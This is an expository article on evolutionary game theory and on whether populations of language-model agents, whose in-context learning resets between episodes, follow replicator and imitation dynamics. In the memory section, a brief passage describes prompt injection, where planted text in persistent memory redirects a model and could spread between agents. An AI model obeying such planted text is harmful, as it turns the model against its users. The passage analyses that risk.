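# In-context learning that resets between episodes, and evolutionary models of strategy change

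## In-context learning, episodes and strategy change in populations

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members play games with one another and whose mix of strategies shifts as successful strategies spread. It was developed in the early 1970s to explain animal contests, and social scientists later used it to describe how behaviour spreads when people copy each other. Large language models, programs that write text one piece at a time, can play the same games as agents, with a surrounding program that gives them the state of play and carries out the moves they write. These agents also change their behaviour as they play, but the change usually lasts only while the text that prompted it remains in their input, so a group of them may or may not behave like a population in the theory.

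### One agent, two matches

A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same while people use the model. Its context is the text it processes to produce its next output, including the instructions, the rules of the game and the moves so far.

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from what is in its context, with its weights unchanged. Suppose a model plays a ten-round match in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect in every round. The model starts by cooperating, but the opponent defects in each of the first three rounds, and each result goes into the model's context. From round four the model defects too, because its context now contains those results.

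When the match ends, the program clears the agent's context. This is called a reset, and the interaction it ends is called an episode. The agent starts the second match with only its weights and standing instructions, so it opens by cooperating, even against the opponent that just exploited it. Because model outputs involve chance, its opening can vary from one episode to another. The agent's base tendency is the distribution of behaviour it shows when it starts an episode with no memory of earlier ones, for example cooperating in nine openings out of ten.

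A model can keep the lesson of the first match in its context, in persistent memory or in its weights. In the context, the lesson lasts until the reset. Persistent memory is stored text or data that survives the reset, such as a file with the note "this opponent defects". The note can affect the model's behavior only after retrieval, the step that selects it and puts it into the new context. Further training can write the lesson into the weights, which changes the model's base tendency.

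*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether a model's lessons are held in context or in weights. On 749 software tasks, the model solved 5.3% with no record of earlier attempts and 76.4% with its own earlier attempts at the same task in context, a gain that disappears once the record is removed. Training the model to act without the record as it had acted with it brought the rate to 51.4%, while ordinary training on the same records reached only 8.0%. Lessons can therefore move from context to weights, but this takes a deliberate training run and some of what was learned is lost.

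### Payoffs, strategies and the population state

A payoff is the number a game assigns to a player for an outcome. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), but both players get more if both cooperate than if both defect.

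In a repeated game, the same two players meet over many rounds, and each can respond to what the other has done. A strategy in such a game is a complete rule for what to do after every possible history. One strategy is to always defect. Another, tit-for-tat, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's previous move. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, write strategies like these as the probabilities of cooperating in the first round, after the partner has cooperated, and after the partner has defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0) and always defect is (0, 0, 0).

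A player can change its action without changing its strategy. For example, a tit-for-tat player who cooperates in round one and defects in round two is still playing tit-for-tat. The same may be true of the agent in the example above, since its switch in round four could be part of a rule that it would follow in every match against such an opponent.

Over ten rounds with Roca and colleagues' payoffs, the two strategies earn the following totals:

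| Player's strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

Which strategy does better depends on the strategies other players use. The population state lists the share of the population using each strategy, for instance 60% tit-for-tat and 40% always defect. In that state, with partners drawn at random, a tit-for-tat player expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 9 = 21.6 points and a defector expects 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 10 = 12.4.

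### The replicator equation

The biologist Peter Taylor and the mathematician Leo Jonker introduced the replicator equation in 1978. It is the rule that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, and dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes over time t. The term πᵢ is the expected payoff of strategy i against a partner drawn at random from the current population, and π̄ is the average of these payoffs, weighted by each strategy's share.

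In the 60/40 population the average is 17.92, and tit-for-tat is above it, so tit-for-tat grows while always defect shrinks. But if fewer than one player in seventeen plays tit-for-tat at the start, those players have too few partners to cooperate with, and the defectors take over. The one-round game has no such threshold. Roca and colleagues point out that any population containing some defectors ends up with only defectors.

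They list four assumptions behind the equation. The population is infinitely large. Individuals meet at random, or each plays against all the others. There are no mutations, so no new strategies appear. Growth is linear in the payoff difference, so doubling a strategy's advantage doubles its growth rate. Because xᵢ multiplies the right-hand side, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, however high its payoff would have been.

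The equation also depends on strategies that last. For xᵢ to be meaningful over time, a player counted under tit-for-tat must keep playing tit-for-tat until selection or copying changes the player's strategy. Glynatsi and colleagues model this with two time scales. Players with fixed strategies play whole repeated games against one another in the short run, then revise those strategies in the long run based on their payoffs.

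### The Fermi rule

In biology, strategies spread by inheritance. Fitter animals leave more offspring, the offspring behave like their parents, and no animal has to know anything about payoffs. A model of people or programs needs to specify how individuals switch strategies. Imitation dynamics are a family of models in which agents switch by copying others, which changes the population state over time.

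The Fermi rule is a common choice. At each step the model picks a learner and a role model at random, and the learner adopts the role model's strategy with probability

φ = 1 / (1 + exp[−β (π_R − π_L)])

where π_R is the role model's payoff, π_L is the learner's payoff, exp is the exponential function, and β, which is zero or larger, is the strength of selection. At β = 0 payoffs play no part and copying is a coin toss. At β = 1 a learner copies someone who earned two points more with probability 0.88, and someone who earned two points less with probability 0.12. As β grows, the learner comes close to copying every better earner and no worse one.

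Physicists usually trace the rule to *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998), in which players on a grid each compare themselves with a random neighbour. Its version of the rule has a noise term K, equal to 1/β, "to permit irrational choices". Unlike the replicator equation, the rule works in a population of any size and lets bad strategies spread by accident. Copying alone cannot introduce a strategy that nobody plays, so models that include new strategies need a separate way to add them. Glynatsi and colleagues, for example, give the learner a small probability of picking a random strategy instead of copying.

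The rule requires the learner to know what the role model earned. In most models that means the average over every round against every partner, which Glynatsi and colleagues find odd, since players remember only the last round in the game itself. The learner must also know the role model's whole strategy, including its replies to situations that have not come up, and copy it without error. But two rounds of mutual cooperation look the same whether the partner plays tit-for-tat or cooperates unconditionally.

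Glynatsi and colleagues relaxed the payoff requirement but kept the copying perfect. In their simulations of 100 players, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and gives the partner a benefit. When learners compared average payoffs, the cooperation rate was 52% with a benefit of 3 and 98% with a benefit of 10. When they compared only payoffs from the last round, strategies still evolved, but the rates fell to 37% and 51%. Remembering two or three recent payoffs recovered most of the difference.

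### How imitation became the standard rule

The replicator equation came from biology, and its use for human societies needed a separate justification. Helbing's *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations* derives the equation for large populations from four assumptions: people judge a strategy by its average payoff, compare their own success with that of the person they meet, imitate each other, and follow a "proportional imitation rule". Under that rule, they copy only those who do better, at a rate proportional to the advantage.

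Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, credits the link between the two for much of evolutionary game theory's success outside biology, because the same equation could describe both genetic evolution and social learning. His proof shows that the link is narrower than common usage suggests. It holds when the chance of copying is linear in the payoff difference. The Fermi rule is nonlinear, so it does not lead exactly to the replicator equation.

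The rule was originally justified by a mathematical result about its consequences. Evidence that people behave this way came later, and much current work does not draw on it. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) applies the replicator equation to political conduct and states that proportional imitation "remains a modeling assumption". Research on the social effects of language models also adopts the rule. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people copy strategies with higher payoffs, and uses this assumption to work out where the models' moral judgements would lead a population.

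### How well imitation fits people

The best-known measurement is by Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They had 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma for money in groups of 16. In 15 of the 25 groups, each student kept the same four neighbours for 25 rounds and could compare earnings with them. At the start, 62% of choices fitted the rule "imitate the best", which means taking the action of whoever earned most in the neighbourhood, oneself included. The share that did not fit shrank by about 4% per round. Students became more likely to switch as a neighbour's earnings advantage grew, and a Fermi curve with β of about 1.2 described the trend.

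*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) treats the 62% as the share of choices that imitation explains. This overstates imitation, because there were only two actions and a student choosing at random would have fitted the rule half the time. Traulsen and colleagues allow for this in their own model by assuming that random choices fit the rule as often as they break it. By that estimate, only about 24% of the opening choices were true imitation, rising to roughly 70% by the last round. Even this estimate may be too high, since defectors usually earned more than the cooperators next to them, and a student who had simply settled on defecting would look like an imitator.

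Students also often switched strategies when they had no neighbor to copy the new one from. Cooperators with four cooperating neighbors switched to defection 28% of the time, and defectors with only defecting neighbors switched to cooperation 25% of the time. Theoretical models usually use much lower rates for such spontaneous changes.

Hiding the payoffs gives a cleaner test. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, ran a similar grid game for 50 rounds with 144 people, of whom 80 could see what their neighbours earned and 64 could see only what their neighbours did. Overall cooperation was much the same in both groups, falling from about 50% to about 30%. But for each extra point by which a neighbour was ahead, the log-odds of switching rose about 2.4 times as much when people could see the earnings. This is decent evidence that visible payoffs matter,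 though Grujić and Lenaerts allow that an emotional reaction to being behind could produce the same pattern. Earlier results were weaker. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), by Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, went back to the same 400 students and found evidence that Grujić and Lenaerts describe as borderline. Other grid experiments had found that people respond to what their neighbours do but not to what their neighbours earn.

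People also learn from their own results. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) studied 616 participants who could pay into a common pot, and separated information about players' own results from information about the other players. They attribute the usual decline in contributions more to players learning from their own payoffs than to reactions to the others. People can also change whom they copy. In six experiments with 1,941 people, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, found that participants changed whom they learned from according to what had brought rewards. However, *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging* describes a foraging game in which players drifted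 towards successful peers even where the resources were placed at random and following anyone was useless.

People thus do use payoff-biased copying, which favours those who have earned more, but they also do a good deal of exploration and private learning. Zheng and colleagues would replace this copying in the models with reinforcement learning, in which each player scores actions by their results, but they concede that this alternative lacks direct experimental support too. Nearly all these experiments record people switching between two actions, so they provide little evidence on whether anyone can copy a full strategy, which is a rule for every history.

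The students in these experiments remembered earlier rounds, and many could see their neighbours' earnings on a screen. A language-model agent can do neither after a reset unless someone builds in that ability. Which of the theory's assumptions (lasting strategies, visible payoffs, faithful copying) hold for such agents, and under what design?

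## Theory: why adaptation that resets leaves the population unchanged

The assumption that strategies last is the easiest of these to satisfy. An agent with fixed weights and fixed standing instructions keeps a single strategy, however much its behaviour changes during a match.

### A fixed map from histories to actions

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write a model's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of its possible outputs given its weights θ and its context c. Experience can then influence later behaviour by only two routes, the weights and the context. For an agent in a repeated game, the context holds the standing instructions, u, and the history of the match so far, h. The probability that the agent takes action a is

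P(a | h) = π_θ(a | u, h)

While θ and u stay the same, only h can vary from round to round. The expression is a strategy because it gives a probability of cooperating after every possible history.

When the agent in the earlier example switched to defection in round four, its input had changed from an empty history to one with three defections. Its map from histories to actions had not changed. Tit-for-tat is a very simple map of this kind. The reset empties the history and leaves the map unchanged.

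The map can be much more complicated than tit-for-tat. An agent might spend five rounds testing its opponent, infer its strategy, and choose the best reply for the rest of the match. This whole procedure is still one rule, though most people would call it learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models to do this in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. The trained models found good replies to unfamiliar opponents within a single match. The researchers then froze one of the models and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort the frozen model, playing so that the model's own adjustments led it to cooperate on unfair terms. The frozen model still adapted in every match, but the way it adapted never changed, so the new agent had a fixed target to train against.

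The argument still holds when agents choose their actions at random, though randomness can make one strategy look like several. Roca and colleagues give an example from the hawk-dove game, a model of animal contests in which each player is either aggressive or peaceful. With their payoffs, the equilibrium is one third doves and two thirds hawks. In any one round, ninety agents that each play dove with probability one third will look much like thirty permanent doves and sixty permanent hawks. Copying can change the mix of permanent types, but it has no effect on the ninety identical agents, because each would replace its strategy with the same one. Many copies of one model with the same instructions are also a uniform population, even when their actions differ. To tell a uniform population from a mixed one, a researcher has to watch the same agents over many episodes.

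The argument also assumes that only the history varies in the context. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three commercial models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and described their play as decision rules that map histories to actions. The rules differed between English and Vietnamese prompts, and when the researchers multiplied all the payoffs by a constant. Changing the language changes u, so the same weights can yield different strategies. Today's date, a search result or a stored note would enter the context in the same way. Weights can also change during use. Mirtaheri and colleagues kept updating the weights of some agents between tasks, and the fixed-map argument does not cover those agents.

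### Ten rounds, then ten more

For example, a large population might play the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in random pairs for ten rounds per match. In each round, a cooperator gives up 1 point so that the partner gains 3. Two cooperators therefore get 2 each, two defectors get 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. Half of the agents play tit-for-tat and half always defect.

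In round one every tit-for-tat agent cooperates, so the cooperation rate is 50%. From round two on, the tit-for-tat agents with defecting partners also defect. Only those paired with each other still cooperate, and they make up a quarter of the population. The rate stays at 25% until the match ends and the program clears every context. It returns to 50% in the first round of the next match, and the same pattern repeats in every match.

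Half of the agents play tit-for-tat at every point on that graph, so the population state does not change. Someone who counted actions might mistakenly conclude that defection was spreading through the population and that something between matches restored cooperation.

Now let the agents copy each other between matches. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | In the half-and-half population |
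|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | −0.1 | 0.95 |
| Always defect | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

The population average is 0.55, so the replicator equation gives tit-for-tat a growth rate of 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.55) = 0.2. Under the Fermi rule with selection strength 1, a defector that compares itself with a tit-for-tat agent copies it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. A tit-for-tat agent copies a defector with probability 0.31.

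Suppose every agent gets one chance between matches to copy a randomly chosen role model. A quarter of the agents are defectors who draw a tit-for-tat role model, and another quarter are tit-for-tat agents who draw a defector. Tit-for-tat's share therefore rises by 0.25 × (0.69 − 0.31), or 9.5 percentage points. Repeating the calculation gives its share in the third match.

| Match | Share playing tit-for-tat | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in rounds 2 to 10 |
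|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 59.5% | 35.4% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 70.4% | 49.5% |

Without copying, every row would be the same. Copying increases the share of tit-for-tat from one match to the next, even though cooperation still falls within each match. A trend within a match is therefore a poor guide to which strategy is spreading.

The size of the second effect depends on whether agents compare average or total payoffs. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), a review, notes that the Fermi curve is close to a straight line when selection is weak. The example is close to that case because it uses average payoffs. If the agents compared their totals over ten rounds, the gap would be 8 points and a defector would copy tit-for-tat almost every time.

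### The fast process sets the payoffs for the slow one

Adaptation within a match cannot change the population state, but it can determine the direction in which copying changes it. If agents that always cooperate replace the tit-for-tat agents, half the population still cooperates in round one. But the cooperators now keep giving to defectors for the whole match, and they average 0.5 per round while the defectors average 1.5. The replicator rate for the cooperative strategy falls from 0.2 to −0.25. Tit-for-tat's retaliation, which makes the rate positive, happens entirely within the match and leaves no trace in the agents' contexts afterwards.

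The timing of the reset matters for the same reason. If the program cleared the context after every round, a tit-for-tat agent would have no record of defections and would always cooperate. In the half-and-half population, the two strategies tie when matches last two rounds, and tit-for-tat does better when they last three or more. Whoever sets the episode length therefore has some influence over which strategies would spread, even though the reset itself does not cause any strategy to spread.

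These calculations rely on a separation of timescales. Play within matches happens many times before each copying step, so copying responds to averages over many partners. *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006) examines what happens without that separation. In its model, s random pairs play between one replacement and the next, and payoffs return to zero after each replacement. When s is large, the results match the standard theory. When s is 1, the outcome depends only on what the two strategies earn against each other, not on what each earns against its own kind. In one of the games studied, the first strategy does better against every opponent, yet fast selection (small s) still favoured the second unless nearly everyone started with the first.

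Their result reverses the forecast for the donation game. Tit-for-tat does well because it earns 2 against itself. When it meets a defector, it gets −0.1 and the defector gets 0.3, so a population that revised its strategies after every match would drift towards defection. (Their model needs positive payoffs, but adding the same constant to all four does not change their order.) A developer who switches agents after one bad match is close to that case.

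When agents adapt, copying spreads their ways of adapting, some of which are easy to exploit. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five animals that each choose between two actions, where an animal's payoff is the number of others that chose the other action. If each animal picks at random with equal chances, the average payoff is 2. Suppose instead that four of them learn from their rewards while the fifth always takes the second action. The learners adjust until both actions give them the same average payoff, which happens when each takes the second action a third of the time. They still average 2, but the fifth animal averages 8/3. Its advantage comes entirely from how the others learn, so an animal that doesn't learn can invade a population of these learners.

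*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) models competition between learning rules. Each player uses a fixed rule to revise its strategy in the short run, and over a longer period players switch to rules that have done better. Under one rule, a player accepts any change that raises its own payoff. Under the other, a player aims for a high joint payoff and small differences between the players' payoffs. When strategies and learning rules change at a similar pace, the selfish rule wins. When learning rules change more slowly, the fairer rule repeatedly invades, because its benefits have time to appear. An agent's in-context learning is a learning rule of this kind, and whether a given way of learning would spread depends on how often anyone changes which agent is used.

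### Plasticity and inherited change

Biologists have long worked with a similar pair of processes, phenotypic plasticity and evolution. Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of organisms with the same genotype to develop or behave differently in different conditions. *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism* describes the genotype as a repertoire of potential outcomes, which is close to defining a strategy as a rule for every history. Water fleas of the genus Daphnia, for example, grow protective spines when the water contains chemical traces of predators. Growing spines doesn't change a flea's genes, so a population in which every flea has spines need not have evolved.

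Plasticity can still affect evolution indirectly. In the Baldwin effect, as *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) summarises it, learning does not change the genome but changes which genomes selection favours. An animal that can learn a useful behaviour survives to reproduce, and over generations, variants that come closer to the behaviour without learning may gain an advantage. If the behaviour comes to appear without its original trigger, biologists call this genetic assimilation.

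Hatakeyama (2026), in *Evolutionary Le Chatelier's Principle*, puts both processes into one model. An organism has an inherited baseline y and an expressed trait x, and the environment has an optimum α. Fitness is

F = −(s/2)(x − α)² − (c/2)(x − y)²

where s is the strength of selection towards the optimum and c is the cost of departing from the baseline. Suppose that s = 3, c = 1, and the optimum suddenly moves by one unit. The trait responds at once and covers s/(s + c), or three quarters, of the distance. The baseline has not moved yet, but the gap between x and y now costs fitness, and this creates selection on y. Over many generations the baseline moves the full unit and the trait follows it to the optimum.

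If c falls to zero, the trait reaches the optimum immediately and the gap no longer reduces fitness. Selection on the baseline then disappears and inherited change stalls. By analogy, effective in-context learning that carries little penalty would weaken the case for changing an agent between episodes. A developer would have little reason to correct a bad opening if the agent recovers from it within two rounds. This is an inference from a model of organisms and doesn't support numerical estimates for agents.

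A computer experiment in *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026) gives it some support. Programs evolve by selection, and a separate learner works on their output. The system refits the learner in every generation and never passes it on, much as a reset discards what an agent has learned. The programs' performance without the learner did not catch up with their performance with it, and on some problems the gap widened over the generations. Assimilation occurred in four of the 63 combinations of problem and learner, and three of those four were ordinary evolved programs with no learner to replace. *How learning can change the course of evolution* (2019) describes a similar arrangement in environments that change faster than populations can evolve, where learning adjusts the behaviour and selection improves the learning.

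Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *Predictability Shapes Adaptation*, apply the parallel to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They compare in-context learning to plasticity, and learning stored in the weights to genetic encoding. In one experiment, small transformers had to label each of 1,623 handwritten characters as 0 or 1. The prompt included a labelled example of the same character, so a model could use either that example or what it had memorised. The researchers varied how often the example was correct and how often the true labels changed during training.

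Evolutionary theory predicts that selection favours plasticity when conditions change and cues are reliable, and fixed traits when conditions are stable. The results mostly matched this prediction. While the labels kept changing, the reliability of the example largely determined how much the models used it. As the labels became completely stable, most models came to rely on their weights, often after first relying on the prompt, a shift that Ku and colleagues compare to genetic assimilation. But when the example was always right, models could keep using it even though the labels never changed. And with only 100 characters to memorise, models relied on their weights first and the prompt later. Ku and colleagues suggest that models first adopt whichever solution is easier to learn.

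They limit the parallel to function and do not claim that the mechanisms match. Two differences matter for populations of agents. First, the weights in these experiments changed throughout 50,000 steps of training, whereas a deployed agent with frozen weights can adapt only in context, like an organism that responds to its surroundings but leaves no offspring. Second, training adjusts a single network directly, without variants that compete for shares of a population, so even a shift from in-context to in-weights learning is not a change in a population state.

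### Very long episodes

An episode can last long enough to contain many matches. Suppose 100 agents play fifty matches without a reset, and after each match the program shows every agent one other agent's score and method. An agent might then write "from now on, I will play tit-for-tat", and that sentence would stay in its context and shape its later matches. The share of agents with such a sentence in their contexts is a population state, and it could well follow the Fermi rule.

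The fixed-map argument still holds for such a run, but it is less informative. Each agent has one fixed map over all fifty matches, which now includes a rule for copying others. Within the run, it is more useful to say that agents change strategies, as McAvoy and colleagues do of a player that uses a fixed learning rule to revise its strategy after each game. When the program clears the contexts, the adopted strategies are lost and the next run starts from the same base tendencies, so the sawtooth remains, with a period of fifty matches instead of one.

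A model can carry a lot of experience in context, within limits. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a small open model 109 tasks from four environments, including a code repository and a database, and put its earlier attempts back into its context before each new one. The best version raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4% with no change to the weights. This could equally be called stored memory, since each attempt began in a fresh session. Space for old attempts was limited, so the researchers either dropped the oldest or stopped adding new ones. In a population whose strategies exist only as text, dropping the oldest text could delete the strategy an agent had adopted, causing a partial reset in the middle of a run.

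### When people do the switching

A population of agents that forget everything can still change if someone else keeps track of how they perform. A company may run several agents with different instructions, compare their recorded results at the end of the month, and drop the worst. Users may move to whichever assistant they remember serving them best.

The Moran process, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, fits this case better than imitation does. At each step, one individual chosen at random dies and is replaced by a copy of another, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) point out in *The Cooperation Ceiling* that players in this model never decide whether to accept a strategy. If fitness equalled payoff in the half-and-half population above, the newcomer would play tit-for-tat with probability 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.15), or about 0.86.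 The population state would change even though no agent had learned anything that outlasted a match.

This objection succeeds and narrows the conclusion. Adaptation that resets does not change the population state by itself, but selection by users or developers can, and researchers have begun to simulate it. Such selection needs agents that differ in their weights or instructions, and people who see the results and act on them. It can also go wrong because, as Foster and colleagues describe for mixed populations, a strategy that works well for one member may work badly for another. A firm that adopts a competitor's most successful agent could do worse with its own customers.

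When a provider replaces the weights behind every copy of an agent with a new model version, all the copies change strategy at once, and the old and new strategies never compete for shares of the population. The replicator equation cannot describe this change because it never introduces a new strategy.

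## Theory: what memory must add to produce imitation dynamics

A developer can change a population of agents by replacing weak ones with strong ones. For the agents to change it themselves, one has to adopt another's strategy and keep it after the reset. Deriving the replicator equation from a copying rule helps show what this requires, because the derivation depends on several things that people have and a freshly reset agent lacks.

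### From a copying rule to the replicator equation

A revision protocol is a rule for how often players switch from one strategy to another. If players of strategy i switch to strategy j at rate ρᵢⱼ, the share of strategy i changes by the inflow from other strategies minus the outflow to them:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ ρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ

This is only bookkeeping and holds for any protocol. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2024), in *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning*, fill it in with Helbing's proportional imitation rule. A player meets a user of strategy j with probability xⱼ, and the difference in payoff sets the rate of switching:

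ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊

The small plus means that a negative difference counts as zero. Substituting the rule into the bookkeeping equation gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ ([πᵢ − πⱼ]₊ − [πⱼ − πᵢ]₊)

For any pair of strategies, at most one of the two brackets is positive, so their difference is πᵢ − πⱼ. The shares sum to 1, so averaging πᵢ − πⱼ over the population gives πᵢ − π̄, and the result is the replicator equation, dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

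With two strategies, the replicator equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂), the form in *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024). The factor x(1 − x) is the chance that a randomly chosen player uses the second strategy and draws a player of the first as a role model.

The derivation treats time as continuous, with players revising their strategies at scattered moments. If agents revise only between episodes, the strategy shares change in jumps. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) constructs a rescaled version of proportional imitation under which the shares move chaotically, even in very simple games, once the jumps are large enough.

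Copying anyone who did better can lower a player's expected payoff, which is a reason to copy in proportion to the advantage instead. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, looked for rules that never lower it, whatever the actions' payoffs, when the player can see one other person's latest action and result. Suppose a safe action always yields 5, while a risky one yields 6 nine times in ten and −10 the rest of the time, for an average of 4.4. A safe player who meets a risky one will see a better result nine times in ten, so the risky action spreads if players copy every better result. Under proportional copying, the rate of switching to the risky action is proportional to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the rate of switching back to 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, so the safe action spreads. Agents that compare scores from a single episode face the same problem.

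### Five conditions

Each part of the derivation corresponds to something a system of agents must provide.

| Condition | Where the derivation uses it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage outlasts the episode | The share xᵢ carries over from one moment to the next | Agents return to their base tendency |
| Stored content changes action | The payoff πᵢ depends on the strategy an agent holds | The files change and the play does not |
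| Content passes between agents | A player can switch to the strategy of someone it meets | Each agent learns alone |
| Higher payoff makes passing likelier | The switching rate contains πⱼ − πᵢ | Flows in the two directions cancel, leaving only chance drift |
| Copies keep what matters | A player who copies strategy j adds to xⱼ and to no other share | Copying a good strategy spreads a different one |

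The storage can be very small. Schlag's players forget everything from earlier rounds, and a newcomer who replaces someone starts with the action that person last used. The population still evolves because every player has a current action and knows what it just earned. For an agent, one line naming its strategy and one number for its latest score would be enough.

It is hard to get stored content to change how an agent acts. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare a stored note to a diary, whose entries help only when the new situation is similar enough to bring them up. They also prove a limit on how much stored examples can help a model with frozen weights. For example, a task that combines 20 concepts in pairs has 190 possible pairs. A model that gets 60% of unseen pairs right by working from examples of other pairs needs at least 143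 stored pairs to reach 90% overall. A learner that updates its weights may need far fewer. The limit does not apply if the model can work out the general rule from its context, or if the stored text states a rule that the model can apply. An agent that copies a peer's match records may therefore gain much less than one that copies a sentence describing the peer's rule.

An observer can easily overlook the payoff condition, because text can spread for other reasons. Agents might copy whatever is newest, shortest or best written. Xu and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that redirects a model. If an agent automatically writes what it reads into persistent memory, an injection in one session can affect later ones, and if agents copy from one another, it could reach other agents too. Such text would meet every condition except the one about payoff.

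### Private memory

If each agent has a private file that survives the reset, what it stores can change its later actions, but nothing passes between agents. Economists have studied this kind of individual learning for decades.

In fictitious play, each player counts how often the other has used each action, treats those frequencies as the other's strategy, and chooses the best reply to it. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) applies this procedure to coordination games, in which players gain by making the same choice. For example, a player who has met seven people keeping left and three keeping right will keep left. If players in these games break ties at random, they settle on a shared choice without looking at what anyone else earned. A population of agents may therefore converge on one behaviour without imitation.

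A player who keeps full counts also responds less and less to each new observation. After ten matches, one more observation can shift a frequency by about nine percentage points, and after a thousand by a tenth of a point. Language-model agents usually work with a limited window. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), pairs of agents try to choose the same name, and each agent has a private list of recent interactions that drops the oldest when full. Short lists let agents respond quickly but expose them to noise, while long lists retain out-of-date information.

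Case-based choice is closer to how these agents retrieve notes. A case, as Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) define it, consists of a problem, an act and a result. The rule, from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, scores each act by adding up the value of its past results, each weighted by how similar the old problem is to the new one:

U(a) = Σ s(p, p′) u(r)

The sum runs over remembered cases in which the decision maker chose act a, where p is the new problem, p′ the old one, s their similarity and u(r) the value of the result. Suppose an agent about to play the donation game remembers three cases. Cooperating with an opponent of similarity 0.9 yielded 2, cooperating with one of similarity 0.2 yielded −1, and defecting against one of similarity 0.5 yielded 3. Cooperation scores 1.6 and defection 1.5, so the agent cooperates. If the similarity of the first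 case were 0.8, it would defect. The retrieval system can therefore strongly affect what the agent does, even when the stored experience is the same.

An act with no cases in memory scores zero. An agent that follows the rule strictly will therefore keep repeating the first act that paid off. Because it has no peer to show it a better act, it may never try one.

Private learning can even produce the replicator equation. A learner might keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned, and choose each strategy with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total. Economists call this rule logit choice, and Mertikopoulos and Sandholm recall a known result that the learner's probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. The x in the equation is then one learner's chance of using a strategy rather than a share of the population. A curve that matches the replicator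 equation is therefore weak evidence that agents copy each other. A better test is to hide the agents' strategies and scores from one another and see whether the curve changes.

### One shared store

In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) keeps the record of past play outside the players' own memories. Pairs of newcomers play a coordination game, each choosing the best reply to an incomplete record of what earlier players did, with occasional mistakes. Aurell and Karreskog (2020), in *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic*, describe populations so large that no one plays twice. Much like agents that reset after every match, the players have no experience of their own to remember, but behaviour persists for a very long time because the record of earlier play persists.

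*Evolution of Social Conventions* (2011) analyses a small case of this model, known as adaptive play. Two players choose left or right, the record covers the last two periods (four choices), and each player picks at random 10% of the time. In the long run, the record contains only lefts about 40% of the time and only rights another 40%. When players pick at random only once in 10,000 choices, a society that starts with all lefts still has a 99.3% chance of showing only lefts after a million periods. Aurell and Karreskog replace the fixed window with sampling that favours recent plays, where the probability of sampling a play falls by a constant factor with each step back in time. Many retrieval systems similarly favour recent notes.

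Adaptive play has no payoff-biased copying, since the newcomers respond to what others did and ignore the payoffs. Josephson and Matros change that one step in *Stochastic Imitation in Finite Games*. Their players see a sample of past strategies and their payoffs, and adopt the strategy with the highest average payoff. The players are imitating from a common record, and a group of agents with a shared log of methods and scores could do the same.

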